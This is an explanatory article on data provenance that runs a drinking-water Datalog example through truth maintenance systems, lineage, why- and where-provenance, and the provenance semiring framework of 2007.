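# Provenance semirings: recording which evidence supports each derived conclusion

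## Facts, rules and records of support

Data provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and the steps that produced it. The word "provenance" comes from the art world, where it means the history of a work's ownership. Glavic (2021), in *Data Provenance*, dates database research on the topic to the late 1990s, apart from a few isolated forerunners. An ordinary database returns only the answer to a query. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, describes provenance as extra bookkeeping that the database does while computing the answer, so that a user can ask why a result appeared, how it would change if some inputs were missing, how probable it is, or what security clearance a person needs to see it.

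As early as 1979, AI researchers had built truth maintenance systems, programs that stored the reasons for their conclusions. Since 2007, researchers have usually represented such records with an algebraic structure called a commutative semiring. Both approaches rest on simple ideas about tables, rules and derivations.

### Tables and queries

A relational database stores data in relations, which are tables with named columns. Each row records one fact. A relation is a set of rows, so their order doesn't matter and the same row cannot occur twice.

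Take a small case about drinking water. Two laboratory reports found solvent in a well, and a map shows that the well supplies a town. That makes three rows in two relations, FoundSolvent and Supplies. Each row gets a token, a symbol that names it:

| Token | Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | FoundSolvent(report 1, well) | Lab report 1 found solvent in the well |
| L2 | FoundSolvent(report 2, well) | Lab report 2 found the same |
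| M | Supplies(well, town) | A map shows that the well supplies the town |

A query builds new relations from existing ones. A *join* combines rows from two relations that have the same values in their shared columns. Joining FoundSolvent with Supplies on the well gives two longer rows, (report 1, well, town) and (report 2, well, town). A *union* puts the rows of two relations with the same columns into one relation; the case would need a union if each report were in its own table. A *projection* keeps some columns and drops the others. To find only which towns have a problem, we project the two longer rows onto the town column, and both become the same row, (town). Since a relation holds no duplicates, one row remains.

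That last step loses information. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show that two rows support it. Databases that use SQL, the standard query language, can keep duplicates, in which case the town would appear twice. The count still wouldn't identify the two reports or show that both rows rely on the same map.

### Rules and derivation trees

The same query is easier to read as a pair of if-then rules. Datalog, a language for such rules that came out of logic programming in the 1980s, writes them like this:

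```
Contaminated(w) :- FoundSolvent(r, w)
Exposed(t)      :- Contaminated(w), Supplies(w, t)
```

The sign `:-` reads as "if" and the comma as "and". Under the first rule, a well w is contaminated if some report r records solvent in it. Under the second, a town t is exposed if some contaminated well w supplies it. The part of a rule before the sign is its head, and the part after is its body. In the syntax given by Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, every variable in the head must also occur in the body, so a rule cannot conclude something about a town that its body does not mention.

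Calautti and colleagues also sort relations by whether they appear in the head of any rule. FoundSolvent and Supplies don't, so their rows, called *base facts*, can only come from outside. Contaminated and Exposed do, and their rows are *derived facts*, which exist only because a rule produced them. A base fact isn't necessarily more certain than a derived one, since it may be a typing error.

Datalog also allows recursive rules, in which the relation in the head appears again in the body. Such a rule can follow water through any number of junctions. The two rules above are not recursive, which keeps the example small enough to work by hand.

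Glavic describes the evaluation of a Datalog program as a loop that starts with the base facts. Each round applies every rule wherever its body holds and adds the heads as new facts, and the loop stops when a round adds nothing. In the first round, the body of the contamination rule holds twice, once with report 1 as r and once with report 2, and both times the head is Contaminated(well). In the second round, the exposure rule combines that fact with Supplies(well, town) to derive Exposed(town). The third round adds nothing, so the loop stops with five facts, three base and two derived. These facts do not show that Contaminated(well) was derived in two ways.

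A *derivation tree* does. It has the conclusion at its root. Every leaf is a base fact, and wherever a fact has branches below it, some rule has that fact as its head and the facts on the branches as its body. Calautti and colleagues use the name "proof tree" for the same object. The exposure of the town has two:

```
Exposed(town)                 Exposed(town)
├─ Contaminated(well)         ├─ Contaminated(well)
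│  └─ L1                      │  └─ L2
└─ M                          └─ M
```

So "exposed" follows from L1 with M, or from L2 with M. Each of these pairs is a *support set*, a set of base facts that together suffice to derive the conclusion. The whole database also suffices, and so does any set that contains one of the pairs, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) point out in *Provenance in Databases* for the queries they consider. The sets worth recording are those made up of the leaves of a tree. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) describes such a set as a "real" reason for the answer, meaning that the derivation uses every fact in it.

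### What was used, and what happens without it

Suppose an official wants to know which sources were used to conclude that the town is exposed. The flat list L1, L2 and M answers this in full and is easy to produce. *Datalog with First-Class Facts* (2024) describes the standard method, which is to keep a graph that links each derived fact to the facts it came from, walk down from the conclusion, and collect every leaf it reaches. The paper describes this as the coarsest and most popular form of provenance.

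A list like this helps people find mistakes. In Glavic's example, a query over six rows returns the people who drink more than one cup of coffee a day. Someone who knows that one of these people drinks no coffee needs to check only one row instead of six. The list also shows that the conclusion still holds if facts not on it are withdrawn, as long as the rules contain no "not". The listed facts are enough to derive the conclusion, so the town would still count as exposed if the office lost every other record.

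Suppose the laboratory withdraws report 1 because somebody mislabelled a bottle. The left-hand tree loses a leaf and is no longer a valid derivation, but the right-hand tree still supports the conclusion that the town is exposed. Suppose instead that the map is wrong and the well supplies some other place. M is a leaf of both trees, so neither is valid and the conclusion loses its support, although we can still conclude that the well is contaminated.

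Nobody could have worked out either answer from the list L1, L2, M. Four different conclusions, each with exactly that list, behave in four different ways:

| What the conclusion needs | Support sets | L1 withdrawn | M withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either report, together with the map | {L1, M}, {L2, M} | stands | falls |
| Both reports and the map | {L1, L2, M} | falls | falls |
| Any one of the three | {L1}, {L2}, {M} | stands | stands |
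| Report 1, with either report 2 or the map | {L1, L2}, {L1, M} | falls | stands |

The town's exposure is in the first row. A stricter health office that requires two reports before it calls a well contaminated would be in the second. The flat list is consistent with every combination of answers about these two withdrawals.

A fixed convention for reading the list does not solve the problem. One convention keeps a conclusion as long as anything remains on its list. This works in an example from Glavic, where a query returns every customer who has placed at least one order. Peter has placed three, and the query still returns him after two are deleted, because any single order is enough. For the town, this convention gives the right result when L1 is deleted but the wrong one when M is deleted, because the two reports remain on the list and would keep alive a warning to a town that the well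 does not supply. The opposite convention drops a conclusion as soon as anything on its list is deleted. It handles the deletion of M correctly, but when L1 is deleted it would cancel a warning that the second report fully supports.

The list doesn't distinguish *joint* use from *alternative* use. The map and a report are used jointly, because the exposure rule needs both. The two reports are alternatives, because either one satisfies the contamination rule. In a query, joins create joint use, while unions and projections create alternatives. In Datalog, the comma in a rule's body marks joint use, and alternatives arise when two rules share a head or several rows fit the same rule. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, remarks that tracking joint use alone is "basically like keeping a log" and that tracking both is essential, above all for questions of trust.

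A conclusion still holds after facts are withdrawn if at least one of its support sets contains none of those facts. One could also check this without provenance by deleting L1 from the database and running the rules again, but that requires the data and the program to still be available, and each possible withdrawal needs a new run. The support sets from one evaluation cover all possible withdrawals.

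The procedure also works in reverse, to find which base facts to delete in order to remove a conclusion. Cheney and colleagues explain that this requires deleting at least one member of every minimal support set. For the town, it is enough to delete either M or both reports, L1 and L2. Deleting the reports also removes the conclusion that the well is contaminated. Cheney and colleagues describe two versions of this problem in earlier database research, one that minimises the number of deleted base facts and one that minimises the loss of other conclusions. Deleting M is the better choice under both versions here, but in larger databases the two aims can require different deletions.

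The structure of the well example is common. Cheney and colleagues use a travel portal in which an agency called BayTours has one row with its phone number and two rows for boat tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns BayTours, but a flat list of the three rows doesn't show that only one of the tours is needed. In Tannen's example, the alternative derivations have no evidence in common. One zoologist notes that cats eat mice and rats. Another notes that mice are grey or red and that rats are grey. A third combines the two sets of notes and concludes, among other things, that cats eat something grey. This follows through either mice or rats, so withdrawing any single note can't overturn it. If both notes on the colour of mice are withdrawn, it still follows that cats eat something grey, but no longer that they eat something red. The conclusion about the town's exposure is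 more fragile, because every derivation of it depends on the same map. An official would want to know this before relying on the conclusion, and a list of three sources doesn't show it.

### Records of files and processes

Much of what is called provenance or lineage in practice is coarser than this. It records which process read which files and wrote which others. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of entities (a file, a web page, even a car), activities that use and generate them, and agents who bear responsibility. OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, represents datasets, jobs and runs of jobs. Its *Object Model* page explains how observations of many jobs, most of which have at least one input or output dataset, combine into a picture of a whole pipeline.

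The health office might keep the laboratory reports for 400 wells in one file and the region's supply map in another. A nightly job would read both and write a file of exposed towns. The process-level record links this third file to the first two through the job. If the laboratory withdraws report 1, the record shows which job used it but not which towns were listed because of it, so every town in the file is equally suspect.

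*Labeling Workflow Views with Fine-Grained Dependencies* (2012) starts from this situation, in which someone discovers that an input was wrong and wants to know which outputs to doubt. It notes that earlier research on workflows had mostly assumed "black-box" dependencies, where every output of a step depends on every input, so a wrong input would always cast doubt on all the outputs.

*Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller example. A buyer asks four car dealers for a bid on a certain model. Each dealer's program bases its bid on the dealer's stock, recent sales and earlier bids, and another program picks the lowest offer. A coarse record of the run contains the request, the bids, the buyer's choice and the dealer who made the sale. It doesn't show whether a dealer would still have sold a car if one particular Toyota had not been on the lot.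 Answering that question, like the one about L1, requires a record at the level of individual facts.

Coarse records also leave open what counts as a dependency. W3C's standard has a "derived from" link but does not attempt to specify when it holds. It gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint, but few people would say the painting was derived from it. In Datalog, the rules determine which facts support a conclusion. A base fact does so if it is a leaf of one of the conclusion's derivation trees.

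Industry practice has become somewhat more fine-grained. OpenLineage now lets a job declare which input fields each output field comes from. Where this information is present, OpenLineage advises users not to assume that every output comes from every input. Fields are columns, so such a record can show that the names in the exposed-towns file come from the map's town column, but it does not connect any one town with report 1.

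Fact-level records also have gaps. They need rules or queries whose workings can be inspected. In the car example, each dealer calculates its bid with a custom function that is opaque to the query language, so Amsterdamer and colleagues must make the coarse assumption that the bid depends on everything the function received. A record of facts alone can also miss events that a process log would catch. If a buyer submits an empty request, the programs run but produce no facts that could carry a trace of the run.

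## Justifications in truth maintenance and lineage in databases, 1979 to 2006

Truth maintenance systems began as a way to stop programs from repeating work. Many early AI programs solved problems by guessing a value, working out what followed, and backing up when they hit a contradiction. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, illustrates this repetition with a deliberately awkward puzzle. Three unknowns, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. The program has to put each value through a very slow calculation, and the result for y must differ from the results for x and z.

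Working through all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. A program that always goes back to its most recent guess needs 14. It discards results when it backs up, then has to recompute them. It also finds twice that y = 0 clashes with z = 0, once with x = 0 and once with x = 1, although x has nothing to do with the clash. In 1987 Reiter and de Kleer went through the same puzzle with a program that records which guesses each result and each contradiction depends on, so it needs only six slow calculations.

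### Doyle's justifications

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) divides the work between two programs. A problem solver uses knowledge of the subject to draw inferences, and the truth maintenance system records each inference and works out which conclusions currently hold. The truth maintenance system treats every statement as an opaque symbol. Ingargiola points out in the lecture notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* that even a statement and its negation are unrelated symbols until someone records that they contradict each other.

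Every statement has a *node*, whose status is IN if the program currently believes the statement and OUT if it has no good reason to. A statement can be OUT without the program believing its opposite.

Every inference becomes a *justification* with two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. A justification is valid when all the nodes on its in-list are IN and all the nodes on its out-list are OUT. A node is IN if at least one of its justifications is valid. Premises have a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid.

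In the well example, L1, L2 and M are premises, and the two rules produce three justifications. A fourth shows what the out-list is for. Suppose that the health office allows people to drink tap water unless it has reason to think that their town is exposed:

| | In-list | Out-list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | L1 | | Contaminated(well) |
| J2 | L2 | | Contaminated(well) |
| J3 | Contaminated(well), M | | Exposed(town) |
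| J4 | | Exposed(town) | TapWaterAllowed(town) |

With all three premises in place, Exposed(town) is IN, so J4 is invalid and TapWaterAllowed(town) is OUT.

A node can have several valid justifications at once, but the system chooses one of them as the node's current support. Suppose it has chosen J1 for Contaminated(well), and the laboratory then withdraws report 1:

1. L1 loses its premise justification and goes OUT.
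2. The system follows current support forwards from L1. Contaminated(well) rests on L1, Exposed(town) rests on Contaminated(well), and the status of TapWaterAllowed(town) depends on Exposed(town). The system treats all three as undecided.
3. It examines them again. J1 is no longer valid but J2 is, so Contaminated(well) comes back IN with J2 as its new support.
4. That makes J3 valid, so Exposed(town) is IN and TapWaterAllowed(town) is OUT, as before.

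In the end, only the status of L1 has changed. If the system had originally chosen J2 as the support, it would have stopped after the first step, because nothing would have depended on L1.

Now the laboratory withdraws report 2 as well. Contaminated(well) has no valid justification left and goes OUT, so Exposed(town) goes OUT too. This makes J4 valid, and TapWaterAllowed(town) comes IN. With an out-list, losing evidence can produce a new conclusion, which never happens with the two Datalog rules alone.

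The system also has to prevent circular support. Suppose a pipe joins the well to a second well, and the office adds two justifications, so that contamination of either well implies contamination of the other. After both reports are withdrawn, the two contamination nodes could still justify each other. Doyle's system therefore requires *well-founded* support, a chain of justifications that never passes through the node it supports. Neither node has such a chain, so both go OUT.

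Contradictions are harder to handle. The lecture notes borrow an example from the philosophers Quine and Ullian, in which Abbott, Babbitt and Cabot are the only suspects in a murder. A hotel register puts Abbott in another city, and Babbitt's brother-in-law vouches for Babbitt. Cabot says he was on a skiing trip but has no witness, until a newsreel turns up that shows him at the resort. The evidence now implies that none of the three did it, although one of them must have.

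The program could accept each alibi by default, through a justification with an out-list. For example, it would treat the register as genuine unless there was reason to think somebody had forged it. When the contradiction comes IN, Doyle's system traces its current support back to such defaults and picks one as the culprit. It then adds a justification for a node on the culprit's out-list, with the other defaults as reasons. If it picks the register, the program concludes that the register is a forgery because the brother-in-law and the newsreel are reliable. Doyle calls this procedure dependency-directed backtracking. De Kleer objects that it may require an extensive search, and that resolving one contradiction often produces others. The justifications also provide no basis for blaming the register rather than the brother-in-law.

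In the 1980s, theorists took up the question of which belief to give up. The best-known answer is the AGM framework of 1985, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which sets conditions for any rational change of belief. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the framework offers little help with data structures or algorithms, and that its operations are intractable in the worst case. They suspect that the older systems hold practical lessons that researchers overlooked once the theory became dominant.

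Doyle's network is a complete record of the evidence, but it is awkward to use. It separates joint from alternative use, since J3 lists Contaminated(well) and M together while J1 and J2 are separate entries. But each justification covers only one step, and the status IN doesn't show how the evidence was combined. Tracing the current support of Exposed(town) back to its premises leads to one report and the map, but not to the second report. To find out what would happen without the map, the official has to withdraw M, wait for the system to update, and then put M back.

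### De Kleer's labels

Doyle's system allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, and de Kleer writes that his own system "was born out of frustration" with this restriction. One of his earlier programs looked for faults in electronic circuits by predicting voltages on the assumption that every component worked, then comparing the predictions with measurements. When two values disagreed, at least one of the components used to derive them had to be faulty. The program therefore had to record which assumptions each prediction depended on, and keep contradictory predictions side by side while it compared them.

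The assumption-based system replaces the single status with a *label*, a list of the sets of assumptions under which a statement holds. Each set is a support set, which de Kleer calls an *environment*. If L1, L2 and M are assumptions, then Exposed(town) holds in the environment {L1, M}, because it follows from L1, M and the justifications. De Kleer writes this as E, J ⊢ n, where E is the environment, J is the set of all justifications so far, and n is the node. An environment from which a contradiction follows is a *nogood*.

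The label doesn't list every environment in which a statement holds. The system keeps it in a compact form with four properties:

- *Sound*: the statement follows from each environment in the label.
- *Complete*: any consistent environment from which the statement follows contains at least one environment in the label.
- *Consistent*: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
- *Minimal*: no environment in the label contains another one.

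A statement follows from a consistent set of assumptions exactly when that set includes every assumption in at least one environment in the statement's label, so one can check whether it follows by comparing sets. An empty label means that no consistent set of assumptions supports the statement. If the label's only member is the empty set, the statement holds whatever one assumes.

Whenever the problem solver adds a justification, the system updates the label of its conclusion:

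1. Take a justification for the node, pick one environment from the label of each node on its in-list, and form their union. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and for every justification the node has.
2. Drop each resulting set that contains another one.
3. Drop each set that contains a nogood.
4. If the label is the same as before, stop. Otherwise store it and repeat the procedure for every node that has this one on an in-list.

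The contradiction has its own node. When the system derives that node from a set of assumptions, it adds the set to the nogoods and removes the set, along with every larger set that contains it, from all the labels.

Each assumption starts with a label that contains only itself, so the label of L1 is {L1}. The table shows what happens if the problem solver adds the three justifications in the order J1, J3, J2:

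| Added | Label of Contaminated(well) | Label of Exposed(town) |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | {L1} | empty |
| J3 | {L1} | {L1, M} |
| J2 | {L1}, {L2} | {L1, M}, {L2, M} |

When J2 arrives, the label of Contaminated(well) grows to two environments, so the system updates the label of Exposed(town). J3 combines each environment with {M}, giving {L1, M} and {L2, M}. Both stay because neither contains the other and there are no nogoods. The labels would be the same if the justifications arrived in a different order.

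Nothing in this example needs dropping. In de Kleer's own, a node has two antecedents, the first with the label {A, B}, {B, C, D} and the second with {A, C}, {D, E}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. There are four ways to combine them:

| From the first | From the second | Union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | stays |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
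| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | stays |

D'Ambrosio (1987), in *Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management*, describes the same procedure as incremental. The system compares new sets with the existing label and passes only those it keeps to the next node. This also handles circular support. If the two wells imply each other's contamination and P stands for the pipe, the second well gets the label {L1, P}, {L2, P}. When these sets return to the first well, the system drops them because they contain {L1} and {L2}, which are already in that well's label, and then it stops.

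When the laboratory withdraws report 1, the labels don't change. The official only has to check whether the remaining assumptions contain an environment from the label of Exposed(town), and can do this for any number of possible withdrawals without changing the system.

Contradictory evidence can also stay in place. Suppose a second map, N, shows that the well supplies a village instead of the town, and the office decides the two maps can't both be right. The set {M, N} becomes a nogood. Exposed(town) keeps its label, and Exposed(village) gets the label {L1, N}, {L2, N}. Only a conclusion that needs both maps, such as a joint alert for the two places, gets an empty label. Doyle's system would have had to reject one map before continuing.

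Rules can also be assumptions. De Kleer recommends adding an extra assumption to any justification that the user may want to retract later. If the contamination rule carries the assumption R, the label of Exposed(town) becomes {L1, M, R}, {L2, M, R}, which shows that the conclusion depends on the rule as well as the map. Removing a justification outright is possible but takes a lot of computation. If the justification had led to a nogood, the system must delete that nogood, restore the larger ones it had made redundant, and recheck the labels.

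A label reflects only the justifications that the problem solver has passed on. If the problem solver never passes on J2, the label of Exposed(town) is {L1, M}, and the conclusion will seem to depend entirely on report 1. Reiter and de Kleer make this point about a generalised version of the system. The supports it returns are the simplest given what it has received, but there may be others that the problem solver never passed on or hasn't yet derived.

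The label also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. D'Ambrosio objects that it can sort statements only into true, false and uncertain, so two statements resting on unproven assumptions look equally strong. Labels can grow exponentially in the worst case, but de Kleer expected the method to be practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because in most problems a few small environments cover everything that matters.

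### Conditions on the rows of a table

Database researchers developed similar records while working on other problems, apparently with little contact with truth maintenance research. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) trace the subject to work on data warehouses and scientific databases, and also draw on research into incomplete and probabilistic data. They do not mention truth maintenance in this account.

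Imielinski and Lipski's 1984 work on incomplete databases was about answering queries when some of the data is unknown, not about sources. Each row of their *conditional tables* carries a logical condition and belongs to the table only if that condition is true. In the full version, a cell may also contain a variable in place of an unknown value, such as an illegible well number.

In the simplest kind of conditional table, each input row has its own true-or-false variable. Three such rows describe eight possible databases, one for every combination of rows that might be present. Instead of running the query eight times, one can run it once and compute a condition for each answer. A join combines the conditions of its two rows with "and". Unions and projections combine the conditions of rows that merge with "or". If the variables have the same names as the tokens, the condition for the town's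 exposure is

```
(L1 and M) or (L2 and M)
```

Setting a row's variable to false withdraws the row. Green and colleagues give an example in which three input rows have the variables p, r and s, and a query returns five answers, each with a condition. If p and s are true and r is false, the conditions for two answers hold. The query would return the same two answers if the second row were missing.

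So a table designed for missing data handles withdrawn data equally well, but it loses some information about how the query reached its answers. One answer in that example has the condition (r and r) or (r and r) or (r and s). Since only the truth of a condition matters, this can be shortened to r, which is logically equivalent. The short form still gives the correct condition for the answer to exist, but it no longer shows that the query also derived the answer from the second and third rows together, or that it found three derivations.

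### Deleting too much and putting it back

Databases often store the result of a query, called a *materialised view*, so that they don't have to compute it each time. When a base fact is deleted, the view may be out of date, but recomputing all of it is wasteful. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, proposed an algorithm for this problem, known as delete-and-rederive. It keeps no annotations and works even when the rules are recursive.

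The algorithm first deletes every derived fact that has at least one derivation using a deleted fact, even if it has others that don't. It then goes through the facts it has removed and puts back those that still follow from what is left. Suppose the health office has stored Contaminated(well) and Exposed(town), and the laboratory withdraws report 1:

| Step | What happens | Derived facts in the view |
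|---|---|---|
| Start | The laboratory withdraws L1 | Contaminated(well), Exposed(town) |
| Delete | L1 took part in a derivation of Contaminated(well) | Exposed(town) |
| Delete | Contaminated(well) took part in a derivation of Exposed(town) | none |
| Rederive | L2 satisfies the contamination rule | Contaminated(well) |
| Rederive | Contaminated(well) and M satisfy the exposure rule | Contaminated(well), Exposed(town) |

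After two deletions and two insertions, the view is the same as before. If the office withdraws M instead, the algorithm deletes Exposed(town), finds no other derivation and does not reinsert it. It does not change Contaminated(well).

When the rules are recursive, looking for another derivation before deleting a fact can leave unsupported facts in the view. In the example of the two wells joined by a pipe, once the last report is gone, a check on each well would find that its contamination still follows from the other's. Both facts would stay in the view with no evidence behind them. If the algorithm deletes both first, neither is available to support the other.

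Delete-and-rederive resembles Doyle's system, which marks nodes as undecided and then re-examines them. But Doyle's system does this only for nodes whose *current* support depends on the withdrawn premise. If Contaminated(well) currently rests on L2, the system does not re-examine it when L1 is withdrawn. Delete-and-rederive keeps no record of current support, so if a well has 50 positive reports, withdrawing any one of them would delete Contaminated(well) and everything that follows from it, then restore it all.

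For rules without recursion, the same paper describes a method that stores a count of derivations with each derived fact. Contaminated(well) would have a count of two. Withdrawing L1 reduces it to one, and the fact stays. A count takes little space, but it doesn't identify the reports, so the official could see that one derivation remains without knowing which laboratory to call.

Both methods keep a view correct after a change, but using them to find the effect of a hypothetical deletion requires making that deletion in a copy of the database.

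### Lineage in the data warehouse

A *data warehouse* collects data from many sources and stores views of it for analysts. An analyst who sees a suspicious figure in a view will want to find the source data behind it. Cui and Widom, in *Lineage Tracing in a Data Warehousing System*, describe this as a way to "drill through" from the view to the original data. It requires finding the exact set of source items that produced a given item in the view.

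In 2000, Cui, Widom and Wiener published a definition of lineage that starts with a single operation, such as a join or a projection. The *lineage* of an output row is the largest selection of rows from the input tables that meets two conditions. Running the operation on only the selected rows must produce that output row and no other. Each selected row must also contribute, meaning that the operation still returns something if that row is the only one selected from its table. Without the second condition, the selection could include rows that don't affect the output, such as reports on wells that don't appear on any map. For a query with several operations, the lineage is traced back one operation at a time.

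The query derived the town's exposure by a join followed by a projection. Both joined rows, (report 1, well, town) and (report 2, well, town), project onto the answer, so the largest selection contains both. Tracing them back through the join gives L1 and M for the first row, and L2 and M for the second. The lineage is therefore L1 and L2 from FoundSolvent, and M from Supplies.

This lineage is a flat list that can't distinguish joint from alternative use, because the word "largest" in its definition means that every alternative goes into one set. That suits an analyst who wants to inspect everything behind a figure, but not one who wants to predict the effect of a correction. Suppose another view counts the positive reports for each well and returns two for this one. That count and the conclusion that the well is contaminated both have the lineage L1 and L2, but withdrawing report 1 changes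 only the count.

Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, give a lineage-tracing algorithm that covers views with sums, counts and other aggregates. It computes lineage on request, which Cheney and colleagues call the lazy approach. The eager approach carries annotations along while the query runs. Lazy tracing does not slow ordinary queries, but it needs the source data at the time of the request. In a warehouse, that data may be in several remote systems and may have changed since the view was computed. Cui and Widom therefore store additional views in the warehouse to make tracing consistent and efficient, and they compare the performance of several schemes for choosing them.

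### Why a row exists and where its values came from

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) was the first paper to separate two meanings of "this answer came from that row". *Why-provenance* is the source data that had some influence on the existence of an answer. *Where-provenance* is the set of places in the source from which the answer's values were copied.

Their account of "why" begins with the *witness*, any part of the database that is enough to produce the answer. They keep only the witnesses that the query picks out, one for each way of matching rows to its conditions. For the town's exposure, these are {L1, M} and {L2, M}. Because why-provenance keeps these sets separate instead of merging them as lineage does, it gives the right result for every withdrawal in the example.

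The collection depends on how someone wrote the query. Suppose a careless programmer writes the contamination rule with a redundant condition:

```
Contaminated(w) :- FoundSolvent(r, w), FoundSolvent(s, w)
```

The variables r and s may stand for the same report, so this rule produces the same facts as the original. But r can also be report 1 while s is report 2, so the why-provenance of Contaminated(well) gains a third set, {L1, L2}, next to {L1} and {L2}. An auditor who saw only that set might think the conclusion needed both reports. The *minimal* witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, are {L1} and {L2} under either rule. Buneman, Khanna and Tan proved that equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses.

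The where-provenance of the town's name in the exposed-towns view is the town column of row M in the table Supplies, because the query copied the name from that cell. If the name is misspelt, that cell is the place to correct it. The two laboratory reports are not part of the where-provenance because neither contains the name, although the town would not be in the view without them.

Where-provenance is even more sensitive to the wording of a query. If the view also shows the well's name, the query can copy it from either FoundSolvent or Supplies. The join guarantees that the two values are equal, so the view is the same either way, but the where-provenance points to a different table. Because where-provenance tracks individual values, it can't show whether the row would remain after a withdrawal.

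The literature does not name these records consistently. Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for a single flat set of rows that combines the alternative derivations. Anyone using a system's "why-provenance" to judge whether an answer still holds after a row is withdrawn has to check whether the system stores one set for each answer or several.

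## The semiring framework of 2007

By 2007, database researchers were attaching several kinds of annotation to rows. Conditional tables used logical conditions, and lineage used sets of source rows. A database that keeps duplicates in effect annotates each row with its number of copies. Probabilistic databases used *events*, where the event for a row is the set of possible database states that contain the row. Each kind of annotation had its own rules for computing the annotations of query results. Green and colleagues showed that all of these rules are the same calculation with different operations.

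### One query, four calculations

Their running example is a table R with three columns:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a | b | c |
| r | d | b | e |
| s | f | g | e |

The query pairs rows of R, including each row with itself. It returns the A value of one row and the C value of the other if the two rows agree on B or C.

The d in the answer (d, e) must come from row r, the only row that contains it. On column B, r matches itself and p, but p has the wrong C value, so only r's match with itself gives (d, e). On column C, r matches itself and s. The answer therefore has three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s.

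| Annotation | Row r | Row s | Calculation for (d, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | r | s | (r and r) or (r and r) or (r and s) |
| Number of copies | 5 | 1 | 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 55 |
| Event | r | s | (r ∩ r) ∪ (r ∩ r) ∪ (r ∩ s) |
| Lineage | {r} | {s} | ({r} ∪ {r}) ∪ ({r} ∪ {r}) ∪ ({r} ∪ {s}) = {r, s} |

All four calculations use one operation to combine the annotations of rows used jointly and another to merge the results of alternative derivations. For duplicates, the first is multiplication, because five copies of one row can pair with five copies of another in 25 ways, and the second is addition. For lineage, both operations are set union, so lineage can't distinguish joint use from alternative use.

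### K-relations

Green and colleagues define a *K-relation* to describe all four cases at once. K is any set of annotations with two operations, written + and ·, and two special elements, 0 and 1. A K-relation assigns an element of K to every possible row. Rows outside the table get 0, and only finitely many rows may get anything else. If K contains only true and false, a K-relation is an ordinary relation. If K is N, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), it is a table with duplicates.

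Each query operation has a rule for the annotations of its result:

| Operation | Annotation of a row in the result |
|---|---|
| Union | the sum of its annotations in the two relations |
| Projection | the sum of the annotations of all rows that project onto it |
| Join | the product of the annotations of the two rows it combines |
| Selection, which keeps the rows that meet a condition | its old annotation times 1 if it meets the condition, and times 0 if not |
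| Renaming of columns | its old annotation |
| Empty relation | 0 |

For the contaminated well, the join gives the row (report 1, well, town) the annotation L1 · M and the row (report 2, well, town) the annotation L2 · M. Both rows project onto (town), which therefore gets L1 · M + L2 · M. In Datalog, multiplying the annotations of the leaves of each derivation tree and then adding the products gives the same expression. Recursive rules can give a fact infinitely many trees, so recursion requires infinite sums.

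### Why the annotations must form a semiring

A *query optimiser* rearranges a query into an equivalent form that runs faster. The annotations shouldn't depend on which form it picks, so + and · have to behave like addition and multiplication.

The health office's database could join the reports with the map and then project, as above. It could also drop the report numbers first, which leaves one row for the well, with the annotation L1 + L2. Joining this row with the map gives the town the annotation (L1 + L2) · M. This equals the first plan's result, L1 · M + L2 · M, only if multiplication distributes over addition. Gatterbauer (2024), in *Principles of scalable data management*, gives a larger example, in which one plan produces r1·s1 + r1·s2 + r2·s3 + r3·s3 and another produces r1·(s1 + s2) + (r2 + r3)·s3.

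The other laws follow from other identities between queries. The table shows this for three single-row relations whose rows are annotated a, b and c. The symbol ⋈ stands for a join and ∅ for the empty relation.

| Identity between queries | Law for annotations |
|---|---|
| R ∪ S = S ∪ R | a + b = b + a |
| (R ∪ S) ∪ T = R ∪ (S ∪ T) | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) |
| R ∪ ∅ = R | a + 0 = a |
| R ⋈ S = S ⋈ R | a · b = b · a |
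| (R ⋈ S) ⋈ T = R ⋈ (S ⋈ T) | (a · b) · c = a · (b · c) |
| R ⋈ (S ∪ T) = (R ⋈ S) ∪ (R ⋈ T) | a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c |
| Selecting every row of R gives R | a · 1 = a |
| Selecting no row of R gives ∅ | a · 0 = 0 |

A set with two operations that obey all these laws is a *commutative semiring*. Green and colleagues prove that K-relations satisfy these identities, and some others about the order of projections and selections, if and only if K is a commutative semiring. Annotations are therefore guaranteed to stay the same under such rearrangements only if they come from a commutative semiring.

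The laws are those of ordinary arithmetic without subtraction or division. These operations never remove a row because some other row exists, so they don't need subtraction. Queries with "not" do need it, and the 2007 paper leaves them for later work.

The list omits two identities that hold for ordinary relations. The union of a relation with itself is the same relation, and so is its join with itself. For annotations, these identities would be a + a = a and a · a = a, which would make + and · *idempotent*. Green and colleagues call the two identities "glaringly absent" and left them out because both fail when a table can contain duplicate rows. The union of such a table with itself doubles the count of each row, and the join squares it.

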